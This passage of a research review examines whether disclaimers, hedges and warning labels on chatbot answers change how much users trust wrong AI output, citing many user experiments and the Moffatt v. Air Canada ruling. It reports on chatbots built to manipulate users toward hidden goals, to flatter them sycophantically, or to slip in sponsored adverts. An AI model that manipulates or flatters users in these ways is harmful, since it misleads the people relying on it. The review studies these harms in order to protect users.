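People who use chatbots at home often have no medical training. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) asked 477 people to try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

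The experiment, which Liao and Sundar preregistered, had eight groups. The chatbot was either more or less conversational, and it came with one of four verification options:

- no option
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button to check the information, which people had to click before they could continue
- the same kind of button, which people could ignore

People found false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. A developer could therefore increase belief in false answers by making the chatbot more conversational, even without removing any caveats.

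The icon alone did not counter this. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked it. People who click an optional button may already be more suspicious than those who don't, so comparing the two could exaggerate the effect of checking. The required button avoids that problem because everyone in those groups had to click it. But clicking either button also showed people whether evidence supported the answer, while the icon was only a warning that the answer might be wrong. The buttons may have reduced trust by supplying that information, not just by making people stop and think.

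Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when its tone was friendly. They gave 199 people six factual questions and showed them the chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. The neutral and friendly versions made the same factual claims, but the friendly one began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

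Many of these experiments made sure people knew about the risk. Skitka's participants could recall the warning, and Peters and Scharlau had their online participants summarise the instructions before they started. Missing the caveat therefore cannot explain most of the errors in these studies. It may still be the main problem in ordinary chatbot use, where nobody explains the notice or tests whether the user has read it. The browser studies, in which nobody looked at the lock icon, are better evidence on whether people miss warnings in ordinary use.

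Skitka's participants seem to have missed the contradiction between the aid and the instruments. To test this, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine a damaged aircraft whose computer showed a fault in one engine while the gauges showed a fault in the other. The students saw both readings and how reliable each source was. Their choices averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), and they generally followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar study about a car, with 69 students, found an average of −0.01.

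Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they don't check other information before acting, not because they check it and give it too little weight. But participants in the scenarios didn't have to look for that information, so the scenarios can't show whether people in the simulator forgot to look or felt too busy. The scenarios also involved no real flying, and the computer gave no fluent explanation.

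A persuasive answer can outweigh the evidence people have against it. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each source the model cited supported its answer. Among physicians who had been right when the model was wrong, 23 of 25 kept their answer if they judged that no source supported the model's, but only 8 of 23 did if they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who found a wrong answer plausible may have been more inclined to see its sources as supportive. Still, inattention alone probably does not explain the result, because these physicians had examined the evidence. The effect of conversational style also suggests that it can outweigh people's doubts, although it has no bearing on whether an answer is true.

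The evidence is mixed on whether people follow automated advice because checking it takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. But in *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts dropped correct judgements about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, although time pressure made their errors larger. Yazan and colleagues made checking easy by putting a web search button beside the chatbot, and people still relied on wrong answers. Some checked regardless of the question, while others never did. Their prior trust in chatbots mattered more than the properties of the answer, so making checking easier may do little for people who see no need for it.

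Checking an answer also takes more than a click. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results. Participants earned £0.10 for each correct answer, which gave them little reason to work through the conflict. Those who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who visited ordinary websites did not.

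## Do general notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" work?

The notice under a chat window reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It is much shorter than the warnings that Skitka's participants received. Two experiments have tested the ChatGPT wording, and neither found that it changed people's conclusions. Two others, with different wording and tasks, found some benefit.

### The real notice after a misleading article

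Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested ChatGPT's notice in the first of two experiments, with 603 US adults. They used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article of 529 words in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners end up benefiting everyone. Each participant was in one of six groups of about 100, which read:

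- an unrelated article about a retiring radio host (the control group)
- the misleading article with a human byline
- the misleading article with a ChatGPT byline
- a passage on the strengths of AI-generated information, then the article with the ChatGPT byline
- a passage on why AI-generated information can be biased or false, then the article with the ChatGPT byline
- the article with the ChatGPT byline, then ChatGPT's notice

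Participants read one paragraph per page and had to stay on each page for at least about a tenth of a second per word. For a seven-word notice that is less than a second, so nobody had to think about it for long. But the procedure implies that the notice had its own page, which makes it far harder to miss than a line of small print. If it had no effect, that is probably not because people failed to see it.

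After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and eight about trust in AI-generated content. People who had read the misleading article agreed with its position more than the control group did, whichever byline it had. Neither the notice nor the passage on AI's faults made a detectable difference to this. The passage did lower trust in AI-generated information in general, but the notice did not significantly lower it.

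A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. To distinguish these, Spearing and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The reasoning scores were 5.78 times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. For trust, the figure was only 1.57. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should end up about 85% confident that the notice doesn't affect reasoning, but only 61% confident that it doesn't affect trust. The notice may well make people slightly warier of AI, and groups of 100 are too small to rule out a small effect on reasoning.

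Spearing and colleagues suggest two reasons why even the long passage on AI's faults didn't change people's reasoning. The researchers had chosen a topic that most people have heard of but know little about, so participants who took the notice seriously would have known that something in the article might be wrong, but not what. People may also have assumed they would spot any misinformation themselves.

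Their second experiment, with 620 people, tested whether more specific information would help. The new article contained seven arguments with invented evidence, such as a study by a professor who does not exist. One group then read a 77-word correction, which outlined the main criticisms of the theory and reported that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. This reduced agreement with the article's position by 0.36 standard deviations. A longer passage on AI's faults, shown before the article, reduced agreement by 0.25 standard deviations, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects was not significant either. The group that read both texts was the only one whose agreement was statistically indistinguishable from the control group's.

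Spearing and colleagues did not include the notice in this experiment, so they never compared it directly with the correction. A chatbot also couldn't routinely add the correction to its answers, because someone has to know already which arguments are false, and a chatbot that knew this could leave them out.

### Medical students who rarely took the advice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the same wording on advice about a decision. In their randomised trial, 186 fourth-year medical students read three clinical cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Some also saw the notice, displayed prominently.

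Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The conclusion in the paper's title is stronger than these data can support. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. Given the 15.3% rate without the notice, the rate with it could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 32%, so the trial is compatible with the notice halving or doubling how often students take the advice.

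The students also relied little on ChatGPT. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average in an earlier meta-analysis of how people use advice. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credibility that a further warning could hardly lower it. A notice could have helped more in Chanda and colleagues' study, where physicians gave up their own answers more readily.

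Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so changing an answer was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The trial can therefore show whether the notice reduced reliance on the AI, but not whether it made reliance more appropriate. The notice may have affected students' thinking. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who did not see it, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

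### Two experiments in which a warning helped

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had ChatGPT answer 54 general-knowledge questions truthfully and then rewrite each answer twice, once with subtle fabrications and once with blatant ones. In one example, "white" became a "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and a brilliant neon green in the blatant one. Each of 419 US participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 to 5. About half also saw a warning with every answer, modelled on one that ChatGPT used in 2023: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

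The warning lowered the average rating of subtly false answers from 3.29 to 3.13 and that of blatantly false ones from 2.56 to 2.30. The average for true answers stayed at about 4.0, so people became slightly better at telling true answers from false ones, rather than more suspicious of all answers.

The improvement was small. The share of subtly false answers that people recognised as inaccurate rose from 25% to 32%, and the share of blatantly false ones rose from 48% to 57%. If 10 out of 100 chatbot answers contained subtle errors, the same improvement would help a reader catch less than one more of them on average. People who saw the warning also clicked "dislike" on false answers more often, but they liked and shared those answers as much as people who didn't see it.

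The setting may have made the warning more useful than usual. Two-thirds of the answers were false, and participants had to rate the accuracy of each one, which gave them good reason to take a warning seriously. The group without the warning faced the same conditions, so those conditions alone can't explain the difference between the groups. Nahar and colleagues also told all participants that the texts were machine-generated and could contain fabrications. If participants learned this before they started, the warning was a reminder of something they already knew.

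*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured reliance on AI advice in an experiment with about 400 US crowdworkers. Each person answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered first alone and then again after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. For the LSAT questions, the researchers selected advice that was wrong half the time.

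One group got the advice unchanged. Another got the same advice with a sentence at the end urging them to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" because the model might not know their full circumstances. For a third group, Bo and colleagues highlighted the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group got advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out the answer themselves.

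These are the results for the LSAT questions, counting only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice:

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. Only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). Highlighting and withholding the answer cut reliance on wrong advice by more, but people in those groups also tended to reject more right advice. The disclaimer was also the only version where people's confidence rose less after following wrong advice than after following right advice. It added little time, but when people had to work out the answer themselves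 on the jar task, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt.

This is the best evidence here for a general notice, because it shows an improvement in appropriate reliance and not just less reliance, but it is still weak. Bo and colleagues tested three interventions on two tasks, so a single result at p = 0.04 could easily be chance, and the groups' final LSAT scores did not differ significantly. On the jar task, people who saw the disclaimer gave the advice less weight but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working in long-term use, because people get used to it. However, they cite a classroom study in which a similar persistent warning reduced students' overreliance on incorrect guidance from a language model.

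### What might explain the different results?

All four experiments put the notice where people would have had trouble missing it, so poor visibility can't explain the null results. None reproduced the usual arrangement, in which a small line sits below the chat window through hundreds of conversations, so the benefits that Nahar and Bo found are probably larger than a real notice would produce.

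Nahar's warning named the kinds of things that might be wrong, and Bo's disclaimer asked people to adapt the advice to their problem. The sentence that Spearing and Kıyak tested is vaguer. But none of these researchers compared one general notice with another, so any of the other differences between their experiments could explain the different results.

The task people were given seems to matter more. Bo and colleagues showed the same disclaimer to the same people on both tasks, and it improved appropriate reliance only on the LSAT questions. An LSAT question contains everything people need to check the advice, whereas someone looking at a photograph of a jar can do little to check an estimate. Nahar's participants could recognise some false answers from general knowledge. Spearing's participants probably knew too little about economics to find the flaws in the article, and Kıyak's cases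 had no single right diagnosis.

A general notice may therefore help mainly when readers can already judge the answer and only need a reminder to do so. This explanation comes from comparing a handful of experiments after the fact, and others are possible. For instance, the advice in Bo's jar task was longer, and some people may have stopped reading it carefully. But if the first explanation is right, the people who most need the notice benefit least from it. Someone who knows the usual limits on paracetamol might recheck a suspicious dose, but someone who doesn't would have nothing to compare it with.

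The studies also measured different things. Nahar and colleagues asked people directly how accurate each answer was, while Spearing and colleagues gave them a puzzle and then asked for their views on economic policy. A text can influence people's opinions even if they think it unreliable. Political loyalties can also change a disclaimer's effect. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment by Kreps and colleagues in which a disclaimer made Democrats doubt a story that suited their politics but had no effect on their view of one that didn't. Among Republicans, the pattern was reversed.

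### Why the same notice can't identify wrong answers

Even a notice that everyone reads and believes has a limit. How far any sign should change someone's mind about whether an answer is wrong depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of seeing the sign if the answer is wrong / probability of seeing it if the answer is right

To update on a notice, the reader multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by the notice's likelihood ratio, which is the share of wrong answers that carry the notice divided by the share of right answers that do. A general notice appears with every answer, right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. If 10% of answers are wrong, the odds that a given answer is wrong are 1 to 9 both before and after the reader sees the notice.

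Suppose instead that a chatbot attached a caveat to 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The likelihood ratio would be 4, so the odds that an answer with the caveat was wrong would rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. Without the caveat, the probability would fall to about 3%.

A general notice should still make readers more careful if they believed chatbots never made mistakes. But it gives them no reason to be more careful with one answer than with another. They also can't tell from it how careful to be, because "can make mistakes" is true both of a model that is wrong half the time and of one that is wrong once in a thousand answers.

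Following the notice therefore takes a lot of time. If 10% of answers are wrong and every check succeeds, a reader who checks 100 answers finds 10 errors, one for every ten checks. At three minutes per check, finding each error takes half an hour. Checking a random half of the answers is no more efficient, since 50 checks would find about five errors. With the selective caveat described above, a reader who checked only the 26 answers that carried it would find eight errors, at just over three checks each, and would miss two.

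As models improve, readers have to check more answers to find each error. If only 1% of answers are wrong, a reader has to check an average of 100 to find one error. People who stop checking may then be using their time sensibly, even though the notice is still true.

Readers can follow the advice to "check important info" with less work by checking only the answers that matter most. They can often judge what is at stake even when they can't judge what is correct. Ten checks per error might be worthwhile to avoid a dangerous dose but far too many for a film recommendation. But readers have to work out for themselves which answers are important, and the notice is no more likely to appear with a wrong dose than with a right one.

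The results from Nahar and Bo are consistent with this argument. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the notice carries no information about which answers are wrong. Their participants could have worked that out from their own knowledge or reasoning once the notice had prompted them to look. An evaluator can't assume that readers who lack the knowledge would improve in the same way.

### Who is responsible for checking?

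Companies may also have a legal reason to show a notice, whether or not readers act on it. Blanchard and colleagues think disclosure gives organisations only limited protection from liability. One of their examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt paid about $1,630 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference between that and the reduced fare.

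Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave and that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

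Moffatt could easily have checked the answer through the link, but the tribunal did not hold Moffatt responsible for the error. The decision mentions no notice that the chatbot could make mistakes, so it leaves open whether a clear notice beside the answer would have made it unreasonable for Moffatt to rely on the answer. Air Canada also referred to terms in its contract but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether they could have protected the airline.

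Courts have expected more checking from professionals. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations, treating this as a failure to verify rather than an excusable fault in the tool. A lawyer has to check citations whether or not the chat window carries a notice, while an airline's customer can normally rely on the airline's own website.

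Whether a person's reliance was reasonable depends on what they should have done, so experiments on how readers behave can't settle it. A court could find that a prominent notice made it unreasonable to rely on an answer, which would protect the company, even if almost none of the customers who saw the notice relied on the answer any less.

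## Do placement and length decide whether a caveat is read?

The experiments on general notices put the notice where people could hardly miss it, so they don't show where a caveat needs to go. Researchers have rarely tested placement directly with AI answers. One small study compares several positions for a disclaimer. Most of the other evidence comes from studies of adverts, manipulation or AI's role in journalism.

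### Top, bottom or bold

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short passages of advice about finance, health and AI. A passage had no disclaimer, a disclaimer after the text in ordinary or bold type, or a banner above the text. The health disclaimer, for example, read "This is general information, not medical advice." After each passage, participants rated how much they trusted it, how likely it was to be correct and how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. These are the results for influence:

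| Disclaimer | Number of ratings | Average influence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 3.12 |
| After the text, ordinary type | 99 | 3.23 |
| After the text, bold | 86 | 3.40 |
| Banner above the text | 94 | 3.26 |

Placement had no statistically significant effect, but the first row casts doubt on the measure. People who saw no disclaimer could have answered 1, for "no influence at all", yet they averaged 3.12. Each person saw several versions, so some may have been thinking of disclaimers on earlier passages, while others may have picked a middling answer to a question that made no sense. Seeing a disclaimer raised the 3.12 average by at most 0.28 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had a similar problem with recall, since some people remembered a label they had never seen.

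The study is also too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the bold disclaimer and no disclaimer would run from about −0.1 to 0.6 if the ratings were independent, but they were not, because each participant gave several. Most participants were highly educated, and Todkar did not measure whether they had noticed or read the disclaimer. After a pilot, Todkar removed a red border from the banner because it was distracting, so the main study did not test the most conspicuous version.

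For the passages about AI, the banner's average influence was 3.11. Todkar interprets this as a sign of banner blindness, the habit of ignoring parts of a page that usually contain adverts or routine notices. But the average is only 0.01 below the one for no disclaimer and probably comes from about 40 ratings, so it is very weak evidence.

### Caveats that readers have to look for

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) gives a more direct count of how many people notice a label in a chatbot's answers. In its experiment, a chatbot worked adverts into its answers and marked them with a sponsorship label modelled on the one in Google's search results. Among the people who got the label, 27 noticed it, four clicked on it for more information and 29 did neither, so about half missed it. A label about errors might attract more attention or less, but we can't assume that readers will notice a caveat just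 because it is part of the answer.

The small number of clicks is consistent with the browser studies, in which hardly anyone opened the linked explanations. This matters for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Google shows no disclaimer when people first see medical advice there. The disclaimer appears only if they click "Show more", below all the additional advice and in smaller, lighter type. Google has said the summaries themselves will tell people when to seek expert advice or check the information.

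People who find what they want in the first few lines have no reason to click, so they never see the disclaimer. An evaluator who read the full text of the summary would still find it.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, studied a similar problem while designing an interface that warns people when a chatbot is manipulating them. In an early version, a small tag appeared beneath each manipulative message. Clicking on the message highlighted the manipulative words and explained the tactic, and a panel beside the conversation listed everything the interface had flagged so far. In interviews with 12 people who tried it, participants found the tags useful and opened the explanations when they wanted more detail. They rarely used the panel, because they found it overwhelming and preferred to get on with the conversation. The panel was further from the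 message and contained much more text, so either or both could have put people off.

They also revealed a timing problem that printed labels don't have. The first warning sometimes appeared before people had finished reading the message it was about, so Smith and colleagues delayed it in the final version. They then tested that version with 488 people who asked a manipulative chatbot for advice. The warnings reduced the shift in people's beliefs towards the chatbot's hidden goal by 78%. But everyone who got warnings also got a notice in the middle of the screen and a short tutorial, so the experiment doesn't show how much the position of the tags contributed.

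The tags were also unusually accurate, because the chatbot recorded which tactic it was using before it wrote each message. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of human annotators. A chatbot that puts caveats beside doubtful claims has a similar problem, because it must first work out which claims are doubtful.

Putting a caveat beside the claim doesn't always help. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people checked long answers more efficiently when the interface ranked and explained the doubtful parts than when it gave only confidence cues. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), however, marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often.

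### Are short caveats better?

The eye-tracking study by Prajod and colleagues compared short and long statements about AI's role in news articles, placed at the top of each article. The results may not carry over to caveats about errors. Participants first read four articles with no statement, then eight more with either a one-line statement of 12 or 22 words or a detailed one of about 60 words. The detailed version also said that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

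The six participants who missed the statement in at least one session were split evenly between the two versions. This gives no sign that length affected whether people noticed the statement, but six people are too few to rule out an effect.

Readers' eyes rested on the page for about 10% more time in total with the one-line statement than with no statement, and about 7% less with the detailed one. Only the difference between the two kinds of statement was statistically significant overall. People may have skimmed the detailed version. It made a typical article about a fifth longer, so reading all of it carefully should have taken noticeably more time. Six participants said such statements were so long that people would probably skip them, as they do cookie banners. However, the articles without a statement always came first, so people may have read faster by the later sessions.

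Of the 34 people whose data the researchers analysed, 22 said they preferred the detailed statement. Fifteen proposed a short statement that readers could expand. This would keep the page uncluttered, but the studies of adverts and browser warnings suggest few people would open the longer version.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings of three lengths in a banner that stayed above the chat. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that had instructions to treat their behaviour as justified. A control group saw no banner. The others saw one of these:

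- six words saying that the chatbot was AI and not human
- 16 words, which included "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- 30 words, which added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being

The six-word banner had no detectable effect. Both longer banners slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, but neither clearly made them less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The 30-word banner had little more effect than the 16-word one. The 16-word banner probably worked better than the six-word one because it told people something they might not have known, not because it was longer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment supports this, since its two disclosures appeared in the same place and only the one that revealed the chatbot's instructions reduced persuasion.

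#### When the caveat is spoken

People can skip a sentence on a screen more easily than one a voice assistant reads aloud. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people each ask simulated assistants four scripted medical questions. In one, someone taking lisinopril asked for a decongestant and the assistant suggested Sudafed. Clinicians had judged that acting on any of the four answers could cause harm. After half of the answers, the assistant added that its information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

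Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the disclaimer (30%) and 4 of the 64 without it (6%). This is a large difference for a general disclaimer, but it reflects what people said they would do immediately after hearing the recommendation, not what they did. In 54 of all 128 cases, people said they would follow the harmful advice, and Bickmore and colleagues do not report that the disclaimer reduced this number.

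Before giving its advice, the assistant also repeated the question, either correctly or in garbled form. People said they would follow the advice 33 times after a correct repetition and 21 times after a garbled one. The garbled repetition gave them a specific reason for doubt, since the assistant had evidently misheard them. The advice was harmful in every case, so the correct repetition falsely reassured some people.

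In interviews, some participants called the disclaimer redundant because they already knew the assistant wasn't a doctor. One said the extra information made the answer more confusing, and another thought the disclaimer was there to protect the company. Some said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. Others liked it, and one said it showed the assistant came from "a real company". Similarly, a respondent in Todkar's study said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Some readers may therefore notice a caveat and trust the answer more because of it.

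Bickmore and colleagues used only one disclaimer, so they can't show whether a shorter one would have worked better. But the complaints suggest a drawback that matters more in speech than on a screen, because everyone has to listen to the caveat, even people who don't need it.

### Longer answers make people more confident

An answer's length also affects how much people believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people 40 answers each from language models, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions.

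The researchers compared people's confidence with the models' own, which they calculated from the probabilities that the models assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share that was right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

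If people's average confidence in a group of answers is 90% but only 60% of those answers are right, the gap for that group is 0.3. The researchers also measured discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With the models' default explanations, people's discrimination was only about 0.6, while the models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were wrong more often than usual. GPT-4o mini, for example, answered 85% of a larger set of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment.

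In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations' wording and length. Each explanation began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

People were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident, so they noticed and understood the hedges. But at the same level of stated confidence, they believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the nine-word version. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since their discrimination scores averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the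 hedges without regard to whether the model was unsure.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people treated length as a sign of accuracy. Longer explanations also contain more arguments, which may have persuaded people, and some of those arguments undercut the hedge. In one example, GPT-3.5's long explanation of what happens when two carts collide and stick together opened with a statement that it was not completely sure of its answer and ended with an argument that the answer was most likely right. A reader who remembered mainly the end could easily have forgotten the doubt.

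#### When the wording matches the model's confidence

To estimate what would happen if models expressed doubt only when they were unsure, Steyvers and colleagues kept the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence and discarded the rest. People's judgements were clearly better in the ratings that remained:

| Model | Calibration error, default | Calibration error, matched | Discrimination, default | Discrimination, matched |
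|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649, so a little over half the improvement remained. Also, nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

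On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and it matched the model's 82% of the time. When the wording matched the model's confidence, they were better at recognising doubtful answers but no more likely to choose the right one, because most didn't know enough about the subject. Readers who don't know the subject need another source to check, however prominent the hedge is.

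### Which advice has been tested on AI?

The best-supported advice from AI research is to keep the answer short, though designers may not see this as part of writing a caveat. If a developer adds a hedge and three more paragraphs of explanation, readers could end up more confident than before. The main evidence comes from old models, but it concerns how people respond to text, which may have changed less than the models have.

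Some evidence on AI also argues against putting a caveat behind a click or in a separate panel. It comes from adverts and a dozen interviews, but the browser studies, which had far larger samples, support the same conclusion.

The advice to put a caveat at the top rests mainly on studies of product labels, and the findings on placement conflict. Sattler and colleagues' review found that placement matters, but Strawbridge's experiment and the one that moved a mutual fund disclaimer to the top found no effect. Readers can usually see a whole label or advertisement at once, but with a long chatbot answer they may stop before reaching a caveat at the end or forget one at the beginning. Neither the label studies nor Todkar's study, which used short passages, tested this.

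The evidence for putting a precaution inside the relevant instruction also comes mostly from outside AI research, from Frantz's experiments with drain cleaner and wood sealant. The interviews about manipulation warnings partly support this placement, because people wanted to see which words in the message were the problem. The advice to keep caveats short comes from Strawbridge's finding that people stop reading before they reach the critical information, and from complaints about spoken disclaimers. The AI studies that compared short and long caveats also changed what the caveats said, so they can't isolate the effect of length.

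Researchers could test placement properly by adapting a method from advertising. *LLMAdBench* (2026) inserts the same advert before an answer, early or late in it, or after it, and asks people which version they prefer. Researchers could put the sentence about checking the paracetamol limit with a pharmacist in each of those positions, in both short and long answers, and include a group that never sees it. They should then ask participants what dose a person weighing 45 kg should take, because asking which version they prefer could favour the position where the caveat is easiest to ignore.

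## Which wordings do readers take as doubt?

Readers who read a hedge may still not take it as a reason to doubt the answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an early experiment with 404 US crowdworkers. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people would know the answer to, using any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Kim and colleagues took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and picked questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

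Each person was in one of four groups, which saw:

- no AI answers
- AI answers that never contained a hedge
- AI answers, half of which opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like"
- AI answers, half of which opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like"

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was wrong.

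When the AI never hedged, people gave the same answer as it 80.9% of the time and were right 63.9% of the time. Those figures were 77.6% and 67.9% with impersonal hedges, and 74.8% and 72.8% with first-person ones. Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. People who saw no AI answers were right 74.2% of the time, so the hedges at best made up for the harm done by an AI that was wrong half the time.

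These averages suggest that "I'm not sure" raises more doubt than "It's not clear". But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, and an exploratory analysis of right and wrong answers complicates the picture:

| What people saw | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer (their own answer happened to match) | 35% | 78% |
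| AI that never hedged | 67% | 89% |
| First-person group: answer without a hedge | 56% | 92% |
| First-person group: answer with a hedge | 48% | 89% |
| Impersonal group: answer without a hedge | 67% | 95% |
| Impersonal group: answer with a hedge | 52% | 83% |

"It's not clear" lowered agreement with wrong answers by 15 points compared with unhedged wrong answers in the impersonal group, while "I'm not sure" lowered it by only 8 points in the first-person group. The first-person group still did better overall, partly because its members were also warier of unhedged wrong answers. The first-person wording may have made them think about the system's limits. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of them mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources, and someone who thinks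 one question was hard has little reason to doubt the answer to the next.

Both hedges also made people reject some right answers. Suppose a model hedges 1,000 answers regardless of whether they are right, and 900 of them are. At the rates in the table, "I'm not sure" would make readers reject about 27 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones, while "It's not clear" would make them reject about 105 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. The figure of 27 may be too high, because people accepted right answers with "I'm not sure" as often as they accepted right answers from the AI that never hedged.

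Hedges prompted some checking. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. But these self-reports may be unreliable. Across the groups with AI answers, people said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, while Kim and colleagues recorded a click on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some people apparently counted reading the titles of the links as reading the sources.

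### The same hedge in the right and wrong places

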